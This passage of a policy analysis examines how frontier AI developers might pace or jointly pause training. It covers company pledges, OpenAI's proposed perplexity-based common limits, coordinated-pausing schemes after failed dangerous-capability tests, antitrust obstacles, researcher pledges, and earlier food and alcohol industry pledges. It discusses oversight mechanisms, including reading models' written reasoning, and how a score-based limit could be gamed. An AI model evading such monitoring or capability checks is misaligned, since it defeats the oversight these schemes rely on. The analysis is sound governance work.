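|---|---|---|
| The US should support work on tools for pacing | Employees of AI companies | Request to government |
| Outside evaluators get employee-like access | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Own-conduct pledge |
| Four layers of controls and audits | Six companies in the accord | Own-conduct pledge |
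| Companies meet to set standards | The same six | Pledge of effort towards a shared result |
| Pause in training the most capable models, September | OpenAI | Own conduct, already carried out |
| Pretraining delayed by at least six weeks | Anthropic | Own conduct, extended if Anthropic is not satisfied in January |
| New frontier models wait 14 days before helping to build the next | Anthropic | Own-conduct pledge |
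| New frontier models wait 60 to 90 days | Amodei | Proposal for a law |
| Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely | Amodei | Own-conduct pledge whose trigger is the company's own belief |
| OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control | Altman and Brockman | Statement of preference, with no trigger |
| Common limits on capability | OpenAI | Proposed shared result, which nobody has promised |
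| Common limits on the rate of progress | Amodei | Proposed shared result, which nobody has promised |

None of these proposals is a conditional pledge addressed to a rival. OpenAI wrote that rejecting superintelligence without human control was a commitment "every frontier lab should be willing to make", but it did not name a limit and promise to observe it if Anthropic and Google signed the same text. Anthropic already had commitments that depend on its competitors in Appendix A of its scaling policy, but the November essay added none.

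Amodei's statement about stopping is strong in one respect, because it does not depend on what rivals do. Its weakness is that it applies only if Anthropic concludes that it can't build AI safely. Outsiders cannot observe what the company believes, and it would have to reach that conclusion just when its models were most valuable. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei explains neither why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely nor why he expects to notice if it can't.

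Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone, a question the writer Scott Alexander put to him. His answer would help show which game Anthropic is playing. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because AI will bring great benefits, and because he thinks it can be built safely. If every country joined, only the first reason would disappear. The other two suggest that he would want a joint slowdown but still reject a complete stop. If so, campaigners who ask him for Hassabis's answer are asking for something he does not want, and his rivals' conduct is only part of the reason.

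### A common yardstick

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a measure that all developers could share, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then for a passage of *N* tokens:

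Log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

A lower score is better. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would score 0.69. The third column below converts OpenAI's scores to equivalent percentages, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Equivalent chance given to each correct token | What OpenAI saw at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
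| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Small improvements in prediction have brought large and unexpected gains in ability, so Pachocki thinks a model's perplexity score could be a warning sign of abilities nobody has thought to test for. He proposed that developers commit to not crossing common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until people can monitor AI well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's method of reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

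Pachocki acknowledges that laboratories are hard to compare because they test on different texts and train on different mixtures of data. Scores also depend on how each company divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with log probabilities that sum to −90 for each. If one developer's system divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other's divides it into 130, their models score 0.90 and 0.69 per token. Under a common limit of 0.70, the second developer would have to stop while the first could still improve its model considerably.

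Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive per-token comparison would make its models appear closer to any limit. Several OpenAI employees replied that the company had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy, which is true because dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the discrepancy. But Davidmanheim's complaint was that a company seeking a common rule in good faith should not leave its rivals to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair.

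The choice of text is harder to fix. OpenAI reported its scores on its own internal code, so competitors cannot test their models on the same text and outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures. A fair test would need new text that no developer had trained on, probably held by an independent body.

Perplexity also doesn't capture much of what makes a model capable. It measures the result of pretraining, and developers then improve their models in other ways, such as training them to reason at length. OpenAI's published graph, covered in Mowshowitz (2026) under *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which appeared almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, adds that a developer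 could deliberately worsen its score while barely harming the abilities it cares about. He would rather limit computing power or delay the use of new models, and he doubts that anyone knows how to establish that it is safe to resume.

These objections are stronger against using perplexity as the sole basis for a limit, which OpenAI did not propose, than against publishing it. A company's scores for its own successive models show whether its pretraining is speeding up, even if nobody can compare them with a rival's. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric to track and hoped that others would follow. Amodei welcomed it as a step towards a common measure, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. But Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reported that no comparable figures were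 available from other labs when OpenAI released its own.

OpenAI repeated the suggestion in its post of 30 November but still did not say where the first limit should lie, who would verify that labs observed it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. Under the White House accord, the six companies agreed to work on standards, which at least gives them a reason to meet, and Altman has argued that a discussion of perplexity could further the accord's goals.

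### What the rivals did meanwhile

Google kept releasing models, bringing out four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. The last was Gemini 4 Neon, which Google says leads an index of coding agents. In September, Google employee Logan Kilpatrick had said that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Freedom Bunker, a partisan site, reports all this but does not suggest that Google broke any promise. Google had signed the accord, which did not call for it to slow down.

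Nobody appears to have matched Anthropic's six-week delay or its 14-day wait by early December. OpenAI had paused in September for its own reasons, and its November graph of pretraining progress already included GPT-6.2 and another internal model.

Anthropic's own pace had not slowed much either. It released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. Earlier that month, METR had found that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). At that rate, a year with a six-week halt would still bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the earlier pace (46 × 2). This fits Amodei's warning in September that progress would still seem fast after a slowdown. One such delay would therefore give safety research little time to catch up.

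The 14-day wait is mild too. If a company had to wait 14 days before using each new model to help build the next, and building took no time, it could still produce 26 generations in a year. A 60-day wait would allow six, and a 90-day wait four. Frontier models currently take months to build, and a company may keep using its older models for research during the wait, so the rule has little effect today. It would start to matter if AI shortened the cycle to a few weeks, and Anthropic would then already have a rule in place, provided it had kept it.

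Delays by one or two companies have a limited effect on the frontier. Suppose three developers are equally advanced and two of them pause for six weeks, at the same time or one after the other. Both fall six weeks behind, but the third developer still builds the world's best model on schedule.

### Whether the delays show sincerity

The delays are still useful if they reveal which companies would join a common slowdown. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because the gaps between leading US companies are usually months, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds a year. A company with a three-month lead would lose almost half of it, or somewhat less if smaller-scale research recovered some of that time. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of willingness to join than OpenAI's pause, because Anthropic had no incident to respond to.

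Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date in November or will see the new one in January. The company also decides for itself whether it has made enough progress to begin. These are real weaknesses, but the blog partly answers them by noting that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" on 26 October, in the filing for its share offering, which also listed the cost of safety measures among the risks to investors. A false statement there could have exposed the company to lawsuits, so it probably did postpone something.

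It is harder to say whether the delay hurt Anthropic. Better security for model weights protects the company's most valuable property from theft, and a company with no interest in a joint slowdown would also want it. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise does not prove that investors liked the delay. They had known of it for a month, and Tech Trenches notes that MSCI was adding the company to its stock indexes, so funds that track them had to buy the shares that day. But the rise gives no sign that the delay hurt the share price.

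If Anthropic announces such a delay, a rival should ask how likely a company unwilling to join a common slowdown would have been to announce one too. Suppose the rival initially thinks there is a 50% chance that Anthropic would join. If 60% of willing companies would announce a delay, and 40% of unwilling ones would do so for security or publicity, the announcement raises the rival's estimate only to 60%, which is below the two-thirds needed in the assurance game. If only 20% of unwilling companies would announce one, the estimate rises to 75%, and the rival should be ready to slow down too.

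Anthropic could make the signal clearer without giving up much. Its embedded evaluators could confirm when pretraining starts and what the company achieved in the meantime. Its decision to hold back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 was better evidence of willingness to slow down, since Amodei said that it probably gave up much of a lead of several months. OpenAI's publication of its perplexity scores is also evidence, because a company unwilling to slow down would have little reason to show competitors where it stood.

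### Capture, a ban or a law

Some critics think the companies want rules because rules would help them. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Regulatory capture means that an industry, or its largest firms, comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. In June 2026, after leaving that post, Sacks mocked the company for warning that recursive self-improvement could end humanity and then racing ahead anyway, according to *What's Happening Now* (2026). Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made a similar charge after the November essay. He argued that rules suited to labs with many lawyers let incumbents keep out new competitors, and that Amodei says nothing about who would restrain officials with the power to switch AI off.

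The charge has some merit. Audits and evaluators cost a start-up proportionally more than they cost a company that has just raised $81 billion on the stock market. A sincere incumbent would still have that advantage, and Le Pogam's question about the officials needs an answer however honest Amodei is.

Other parts of the proposal don't fit the charge well. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would first affect the companies at the frontier, and a smaller firm that trains a weaker model would escape it. Amodei also wants a federal law that sets minimum requirements, which states may exceed in most areas, and that leaves companies liable for harm even when they comply. A company that hoped to control its regulator would more likely ask for a single weak federal rule and protection from lawsuits. The best test of the charge will be whether the thresholds in an actual bill cover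 Anthropic's smaller competitors.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders think slowing down is not enough. They have proposed a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, and Casar responded to Amodei's essay by writing, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026). A slowdown would only postpone the disaster if such a system would be beyond human control whenever it arrived.

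Amodei can reply that the extra time would change the outcome, because researchers could use it to learn how to control such systems. That depends on whether the research succeeds and whether anyone could tell. Stein-Perlman's doubt about the evidence for resuming is therefore as serious a problem for Amodei as for OpenAI. A ban would not require that evidence, but an American ban would leave developers in other countries free to continue, which is Amodei's objection to a pause.

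Amodei has become blunter since September about how to bind competitors. UA.News reports that he thinks only a law can secure widespread compliance, and he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) takes the same position. It distinguishes results that the company controls from those it can achieve only with others, and one of its goals is that safety become "a universal practice backstopped by law". OpenAI's November post relies on standards that the labs would share and gives governments no specific role.

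For American companies, events since September favour Amodei's view. His first essay led one rival to make a matching pledge on evaluators, and the accord led six companies to promise audits, but neither produced a common limit on training. A law could bind Google and Meta without their agreement. It would reach developers in China only through the international coordination that Amodei left for his third step, and it would face the measurement problem that OpenAI has at least begun to address. It would also need auditors who look beyond the documents companies write to comply with it. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept a separate policy that it treats as the real one.

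## Schemes for a coordinated pause, and competition law

OpenAI's call for common limits leaves open what the other developers should do when one of them reaches a limit. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett had already proposed that all frontier developers pause related work whenever one of them finds a sufficiently dangerous capability in a model. Lawyers have since asked whether competition law allows competitors to make such an agreement.

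### From one failed test to a joint pause

The scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outsiders test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to develop biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops work on similar models, restricts access to those already in use and publishes no related research.
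3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The first developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards, preferably with an outside body overseeing the work.
5. Developers resume once they have met certain safety conditions.

Each developer in effect pledges to pause if a rival's model fails a test. The developer whose model fails must pause first, and the others must follow. This avoids the flaw in the pledge "I pause if you pause", which two firms can keep without either pausing.

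The scheme also encourages developers to test and report honestly. A developer that pauses alone for three months falls three months behind, so it has a reason to test gently or keep quiet about the result. If its rivals pause too, it keeps its place. But developers then pause more often, because they also pause for their rivals' failures. If each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of failing a test in a given year, a developer that pauses only when its own models fail has a 10% chance of pausing that year. Under the joint scheme the chance is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵), if all their models count as similar.

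Alaga and Schuett don't define when models count as similar, though they mention architecture, size, training data and computing power as possible criteria. They also leave open what counts as failing a test and what a developer must show before it restarts. They acknowledge that there is no empirical evidence yet for the scheme's benefits. In a survey they cite, 93% of 51 experts agreed that a lab should pause if it detects sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but this supports a pause by the lab itself (step 2), not by its rivals (step 3).

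### Four versions

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to run the scheme. A hypothetical case with five developers, A to E, helps to compare them. A's newest model fails a safety test because it is too good at breaking into computer systems. The others are training similar models, and E would take the lead if it were the only one to continue.

If pausing is voluntary, no firm has promised anything. Firm A publishes the result and stops, and the public and outside researchers press the others to follow. A cannot count on all four to do so, so it may prefer to keep the result to itself. The pause is believable only because firms risk whistleblowers and public anger, and that risk fades as attention moves on.

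Under a pausing agreement, the five developers sign one contract. An outside body runs the tests, and if A's model fails one, A must tell the other four, who must then stop. Each firm's pledge depends on everyone's test results, and all five decide together when to restart. The contract sets a penalty for carrying on, which must be large enough to outweigh the gain even though a firm might not be caught. If E expects to earn an extra $2 billion by continuing to train, and thinks its rivals have a 50% chance of noticing, a penalty below $4 billion will not deter it. Detection is the weak point, because the developers monitor one another but cannot see inside each other's data centres.

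In the third version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor. The auditor finds the fault in A's model and tells the others, which have promised to stop when it says so and to restart only with its permission. Their pledges still depend on A's result, but A cannot hide the failure and E cannot decide for itself that its model is safe. The auditor can also use its access to check that they have stopped. However, the developers would have to trust one organisation with decisions that could cost them billions of dollars, and E could still break its contract and pay damages.

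In the fourth version, the law requires developers to commission tests and to pause after a failure. A reports to a regulator, which alerts the other four and can investigate and fine any that break the rules. E now only needs to believe that the regulator will act against rivals that don't pause, not that those rivals are willing to pause. A law can also bind a developer that would never have signed a contract, though it may not bind one abroad.

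| Version | Who tells the other developers | Who checks that they stop | Who decides when to restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | A, by publishing the result | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and the public | Each developer |
| Agreement | A | The other developers | All five together |
| One auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal duty | The regulator | The regulator | The regulator |

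Alaga and Schuett think the auditor version best balances usefulness and feasibility, and that the law should eventually require pauses. They also see ways any version could go wrong. A developer in the lead might trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back its rivals. Developers might keep improving their methods on small models, then make a sudden leap when they return to full-scale training.

A pause by American developers could also let Chinese developers catch up. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett thought this fear was overblown, partly because Chinese firms had little incentive to build frontier language models. That reason looks weaker now that Amodei estimates the American lead is rarely more than a year.

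### Why an agreement to stop can be illegal

Competitors restrict output when they agree to limit what they produce, develop or offer for sale. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against such agreements since 1890, bans those "in restraint of trade". *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains the two ways courts apply it. They usually condemn agreements to fix prices or restrict output without considering their benefits (the per se rule). They judge most other agreements by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm (the rule of reason). The teams in a sports league, for example, must agree on the size of the field before they can sell a match, so a court will consider what the league's rules achieve.

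A company that pauses on its own has made no agreement, and US courts do not find one merely because competitors watch one another and act alike. Anthropic could postpone its next training run by six weeks, even if it hoped that OpenAI would do the same. If the two companies agreed on the delay, they might break competition law.

The law therefore discourages the promises that would make a joint pause safer for each firm. A developer is more willing to stop if its rivals have promised to stop too, but a court may condemn that exchange of promises as an unlawful agreement. Even public statements carry some risk. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, AI subscribers filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs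 allege an unlawful agreement to slow AI development, citing the essay and rival executives' public support for it. This is weak evidence of an agreement, but the suit gives other executives a reason not to support a slowdown publicly.

A safety motive may not be much of a defence under competition law. The National Society of Professional Engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from the dangers of cheap engineering, but the Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. One antitrust specialist surveyed in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, thinks the case arguably prevents courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition.

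David Lawrence, a former policy director of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, is more optimistic. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence*, he argues that agreements that prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition. He also relies on the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which can protect a restriction that is secondary to legitimate cooperation. John Bergmayer, of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks the companies weakened their position by talking about slowing down, when they could have proposed joint safety protocols and treated slower releases as a consequence.

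### How the four versions fare

Felstead sees little antitrust risk when firms pause voluntarily, because there is no agreement, and none when the law requires them to pause. An agreement to pause carries considerable risk, since a court could treat it as an output restriction and condemn it under the per se rule.

Schemes that use a third-party auditor are the difficult case. Alaga and Schuett suggest that using a third party might avoid some antitrust problems, but Felstead points out that one firm's failed test would still suppress another firm's output. If the auditor were independent and its tests objective, the developers could plausibly argue that the rule of reason should apply.

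The law on intermediaries is unsettled, as recent cases about pricing software show. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a claim that Atlantic City casinos had fixed room rates by feeding private data into the same software. Another appeals court had upheld the dismissal of a similar claim about Las Vegas the year before. An auditor that tells AI developers only to stop would share much less information than the casinos allegedly did, but the developers' promises to obey the auditor might still amount to an agreement.

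Felstead also considers the promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing with a careful rival and assist it. OpenAI could lawfully stop competing on its own, but the rival would presumably have to consent to its help. If they agreed on terms, a court might treat the agreement as a restriction on output.

Felstead suggests several remedies:

- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993. The Act puts joint research under the rule of reason and lets companies that notify the authorities limit damages to the actual loss, instead of three times that amount. It excludes output restrictions, so Felstead would add an exception for pauses that respond to a specific risk, have a time limit and are open to review.
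- Congress could exempt the sharing of information about AI risks, as it did for cybersecurity threats in 2015. This would protect the warning in step 3 but probably not the pause that follows.
- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could replace the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024.
- Developers could describe a planned pause to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether it currently intends to sue.

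Guidelines and letters are quicker than legislation but weaker. The Justice Department can change its position after sending a letter, and neither stops customers from suing. The old guidelines would not have helped much either, because they protected joint research if at least three independent efforts could serve as close substitutes, and a pause that included every frontier developer would leave none. Felstead also mentions section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president arrange voluntary agreements for national defence and gives companies that join them a defence against antitrust claims.

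### What the authorities have said

Amodei wrote in September that the US government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded that people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not need a waiver to talk about safety.

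Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, also thought that existing law left room for safety cooperation, and offered to meet any frontier lab with a concern. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the department was considering new guidance. Woodward alluded to a 2014 policy statement by the two agencies that allows companies to share technical information about cyber threats. As Mondaq notes, that statement does not necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

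AI companies may have wanted more than permission to talk. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that they had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a much narrower bill, which would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. By September it had reportedly become part of the annual defence bill (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*). Developer A could use such a law to warn B, C, D and E, but the law would not cover an agreement among the five to stop.

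Other bills come closer to a legal duty. In July 2026 members of Congress proposed tests before deployment and a requirement that developers be able to shut down their most powerful systems, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would require risk plans, incident reports and reviews by independent verifiers. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that its sponsor hoped for a hearing in November. These bills cover parts of the first two steps, but none of the duties described would require B, C, D and E to stop because A's model had failed.

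Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, as well as concerted practices, in which companies coordinate without a formal agreement. A senior European Commission official confirmed in March 2026 that a concerted practice can be enough for a case about pricing algorithms, according to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026). Developers that arranged a pause in private talks could therefore be liable even if they signed nothing. Article 101 can exempt agreements that promote technical progress and benefit consumers, but not if they let the parties eliminate competition. A pause by every frontier developer might do that for a time.

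The Commission also fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to do better than emissions law required, after they had worked together on technology to reduce emissions, Clubic reports. A common safety standard for AI would be easier to defend if each developer remained free to exceed it.

Neither the Commission nor the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) appears to have taken a public position on AI pauses. The CMA's head, Sarah Cardell, warned in 2024 about an "interconnected web" of partnerships between the largest US technology firms and AI companies, according to Bloomberg's *Big Tech’s Call for Light Touch on AI Falls Flat With Enforcers* (2024). In February 2026 the CMA began investigating whether hotel chains had shared information through a common data provider. An auditor with several developers as clients would have to avoid passing on their commercial plans.

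### The case against an exemption

Critics of an exemption fear that, besides protecting the public from AI, it would shield the leading companies from competition. Ferguson warned that new regulation would keep out challengers while the exemption let the incumbents cooperate. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". *The “Safety” Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, argues that a company that helps to set a safety threshold can influence whether and when a competitor's model passes it.

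Most of the Chamber of Commerce's experts opposed a formal exemption but saw some value in guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because agencies can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal an obsolete law. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse and proposes structured safety talks instead.

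These arguments are convincing for talks, joint tests and warnings, which existing law probably allows already, but less so for a joint pause. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that authorities or courts could treat such an agreement as a restriction on output, and that existing legal protections only partly cover it. Brazil's soy traders spent almost a year under investigation for a joint refusal that the Supreme Court later declared constitutional, and AI developers could expect a similar wait.

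An exemption could still answer much of the criticism. It could protect only pauses that follow a failed test chosen by an outside body, and it could have a fixed date for review. It could also require the companies to let smaller developers join on the same terms and forbid any discussion of prices or customers. A law requiring the pause would be safer, because the companies would not need to agree on anything. Either measure would have to pass a Congress in which Democrats had just won both chambers. According to Lau and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, it was not yet clear what form the Democrats' work on AI would take.

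### A pledge by researchers

Under a proposal from May 2026, individual researchers rather than companies would sign a threshold pledge to stop work on AI capabilities for a set number of months. The pledge would take effect once enough researchers at each frontier laboratory had signed. Signatories could take leave, walk out or work only on safety. The author took the idea partly from biologists who had agreed not to create "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules.

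Requiring signatures at every laboratory prevents anyone from giving a rival the lead by stopping work alone, but it also gives each laboratory's staff a veto. The first list had seven laboratories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If each had an independent 80% chance of reaching its threshold, the pledge would have a 21% chance of taking effect. Removing the two Chinese companies would raise that chance to 33%, but American researchers might then refuse to sign for fear of helping China.

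A website would publish the number of signatures at each laboratory without naming the laboratories. Researchers could see how many others were willing, as in an assurance contract, without immediately risking their jobs. But the organisers would have to confirm where each signatory worked, and the author knew of no risk-free way to check a work email address. Signatures would also go out of date as people changed jobs.

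Walking out could harm researchers far more than signing would. They might lose their jobs, and those in the United States on H-1B work visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Researchers in China could face consequences beyond dismissal. Competition law would probably be a smaller obstacle, since US law exempts much of what workers do together in labour disputes. But the exemption might not cover a walkout over the dangers of a product.

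The stoppage might also come too late to matter, because developers need their researchers less as AI does more of the research. One reader of the proposal estimated that less trustworthy laboratories were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long stoppage would fail unless staff at those laboratories joined too.

The author argued that even a failed pledge would strengthen the case for government action by showing that researchers were reluctant to act. That inference is doubtful, because a researcher who wants a pause may refuse to sign for fear of losing the job that their visa or mortgage depends on.

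### Starting with one company

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose a first step that needs no agreement with rivals. They want every developer to answer three questions in public:

1. Who inside the organisation can stop a decision, and who answers for letting it go ahead?
2. Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
3. What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

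An answer must include a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a power to stop. If nobody has used or tested that power, the developer must say so. Three proposed measures are meant to meet this standard. A named person would be responsible for every consequential decision, an independent supervisor could halt certain work, and the developer would publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it.

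The third measure would show when checking falls behind. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every three months, and its only review team needs four months for each. The first review ends four months after its model is ready, but the sixth ends nine months after, when the developer has already built three more models. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the attack on Hugging Face as a real delay of this kind, because OpenAI engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until an audit in July.

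They arrange the measures on three rungs. On the first, a developer publishes who holds each power, a record of its decisions, the two times, and the checks it must finish before the next step. On the second, a contract gives an outside supervisor the power to stop work. Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators gives outsiders access but not that power. On the third, a law makes the arrangement permanent.

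A developer can take the first step whatever its rivals do, because it reveals how the company makes decisions, not how its models work. It also raises few antitrust problems, since the developer acts alone. But the first step doesn't require anyone to slow down. A binding limit is left to the second step because a company that bound itself alone could fall behind. If several developers then signed contracts with the same limit, they could face the same antitrust questions as the clients of a shared auditor.

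Rosenbacke and colleagues examined fifty older mechanisms, including referees, quarantine and product recalls, to support starting small. They found that almost all had begun as one rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. But a list of established mechanisms cannot show how many similar first steps never became established. Such a first step would still help a rival, a regulator or a court judge a later joint pause. For example, if a developer had already named the person who can stop a training run, outsiders would know whom to ask whether it had stopped.

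## Who deserves credit or blame for a shared result

A joint pledge can reach its target even if the firms that made it change very little. In the early 2010s, American food companies pledged to sell fewer calories, and British drinks companies pledged to sell less alcohol. Critics said this had happened in both cases, and the disputes were about the baseline.

### Calories that were already falling

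In May 2010, 16 companies, including Coca-Cola, PepsiCo, Kraft and Kellogg, jointly pledged through the Healthy Weight Commitment Foundation to sell 1 trillion fewer calories a year in the United States by 2012 than in 2007, and 1.5 trillion fewer by 2015. According to *Food Companies’ Calorie-Reduction Pledges to Improve U.S. Diet* (Slining, Ng and Popkin, 2012), the companies supplied about 25% of the calories Americans consumed, so they took on a matching share of the cut that researchers thought necessary to prevent excessive weight gain. This share came to about 14 calories a day per person, or 2.2% of what the companies had sold in 2007.

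The food and drink companies easily beat their target. Ng, Slining and Popkin (2014), in *The Healthy Weight Commitment Foundation Pledge*, found that the companies sold 6.4 trillion fewer calories in 2012 than in 2007, a fall of 10.6%. Their sales fell by 78 calories a day per person, compared with 11 for other national brands. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, the charity that paid for the evaluation, announced the result in January 2014 in *Major Food, Beverage Companies Remove 6.4 Trillion Calories from U.S. Marketplace*.

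The comparison with other brands seems to favour the pledge, because companies that had not signed faced the same recession and the same shoppers, but it assumes that both groups' sales would have followed the same trend without a pledge. Ng and Popkin (2014) tested this assumption in a second paper, *The Healthy Weight Commitment Foundation Pledge*, using the purchases of households with children from 2000 to 2012 and allowing for food prices, the recession and changes in the households.

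Purchases of the signatories' products had been falling since before 2008. After 2008 they fell less than expected from the earlier trend, while purchases of other name brands and of shops' own brands fell more than expected. If the signatories' earlier trend had continued, these households would have bought 42 fewer calories per person per day in 2012 than they did. That difference is three times the pledge's entire target for 2015, although the two figures cover different groups of people.

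The finding shows that the 6.4 trillion calories do not measure what the pledge achieved, but it does not show that the pledge did harm. A decline may slow for many reasons, and Ng and Popkin's post-pledge period starts in 2008, more than two years before the companies promised anything.

In *The food industry's trillion calorie reduction challenge, evaluated* (2014), the nutrition scholar Marion Nestle quotes a commentary by Dariush Mozaffarian of Tufts University, who called the companies' pledge a "sham" that turned falling sales into self-promotion. The data can't establish what the companies intended. But they set their target in 2010 and measured it from 2007, so falling sales in 2008 and 2009 already counted towards it.

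The headline figure was still in use after the correction. Partnership for Healthier America's *Healthy Weight Commitment Foundation* records that the charity gave the companies' foundation an award in 2016, and credits the foundation with "exceeding its pledge by more than 400 percent". The correct figure is 327%, since 6.4 trillion is about 4.3 times 1.5 trillion. According to *The Effectiveness of Partnerships With Commercial Actors to Improve Food Environments*, the charity was also a party to the 2010 agreement with the companies, so it was praising its own project.

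### A billion units of alcohol

Thirty-three British drinks producers, retailers and trade bodies pledged in March 2012 to take a billion units of alcohol a year off the market by the end of 2015, mainly by offering weaker drinks. A unit is 10 ml of pure alcohol, and a billion units was about 2% of the 2011 total. The pledge was part of the Public Health Responsibility Deal, a partnership between government and industry.

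The government declared success two years early. The Department of Health's *Responsibility Deal* (2014) counted 1.9 billion fewer units of alcohol in 2013 than in 2011, and attributed 1.3 billion of them to weaker drinks. To exclude changes in how much people bought, it multiplied the 2011 volume of each type of drink by its average strength in 2011 and in 2013, and took the difference. Nearly all of the 1.3 billion came from beer, whose average strength fell from 4.42% to 4.14%. Across 42.5 million hectolitres, that is a reduction of about 1.2 billion units.

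Holmes, Angus and Meier (2015), in *UK alcohol industry's 'billion units pledge'*, asked the department to withdraw the report. Their main complaint was about the base year. The department's first report, in April 2014, had found a reduction of 253 million units in the pledge's first year, but its second report put that reduction at 1,111 million. Most of the difference came from the tax authority's revision of its figure for the volume of beer in 2011, which raised the calculated average strength of beer that year from 4.21% to 4.42%. The revision increased the measured fall in strength by 2013 from 0.07 to 0.28 percentage points.

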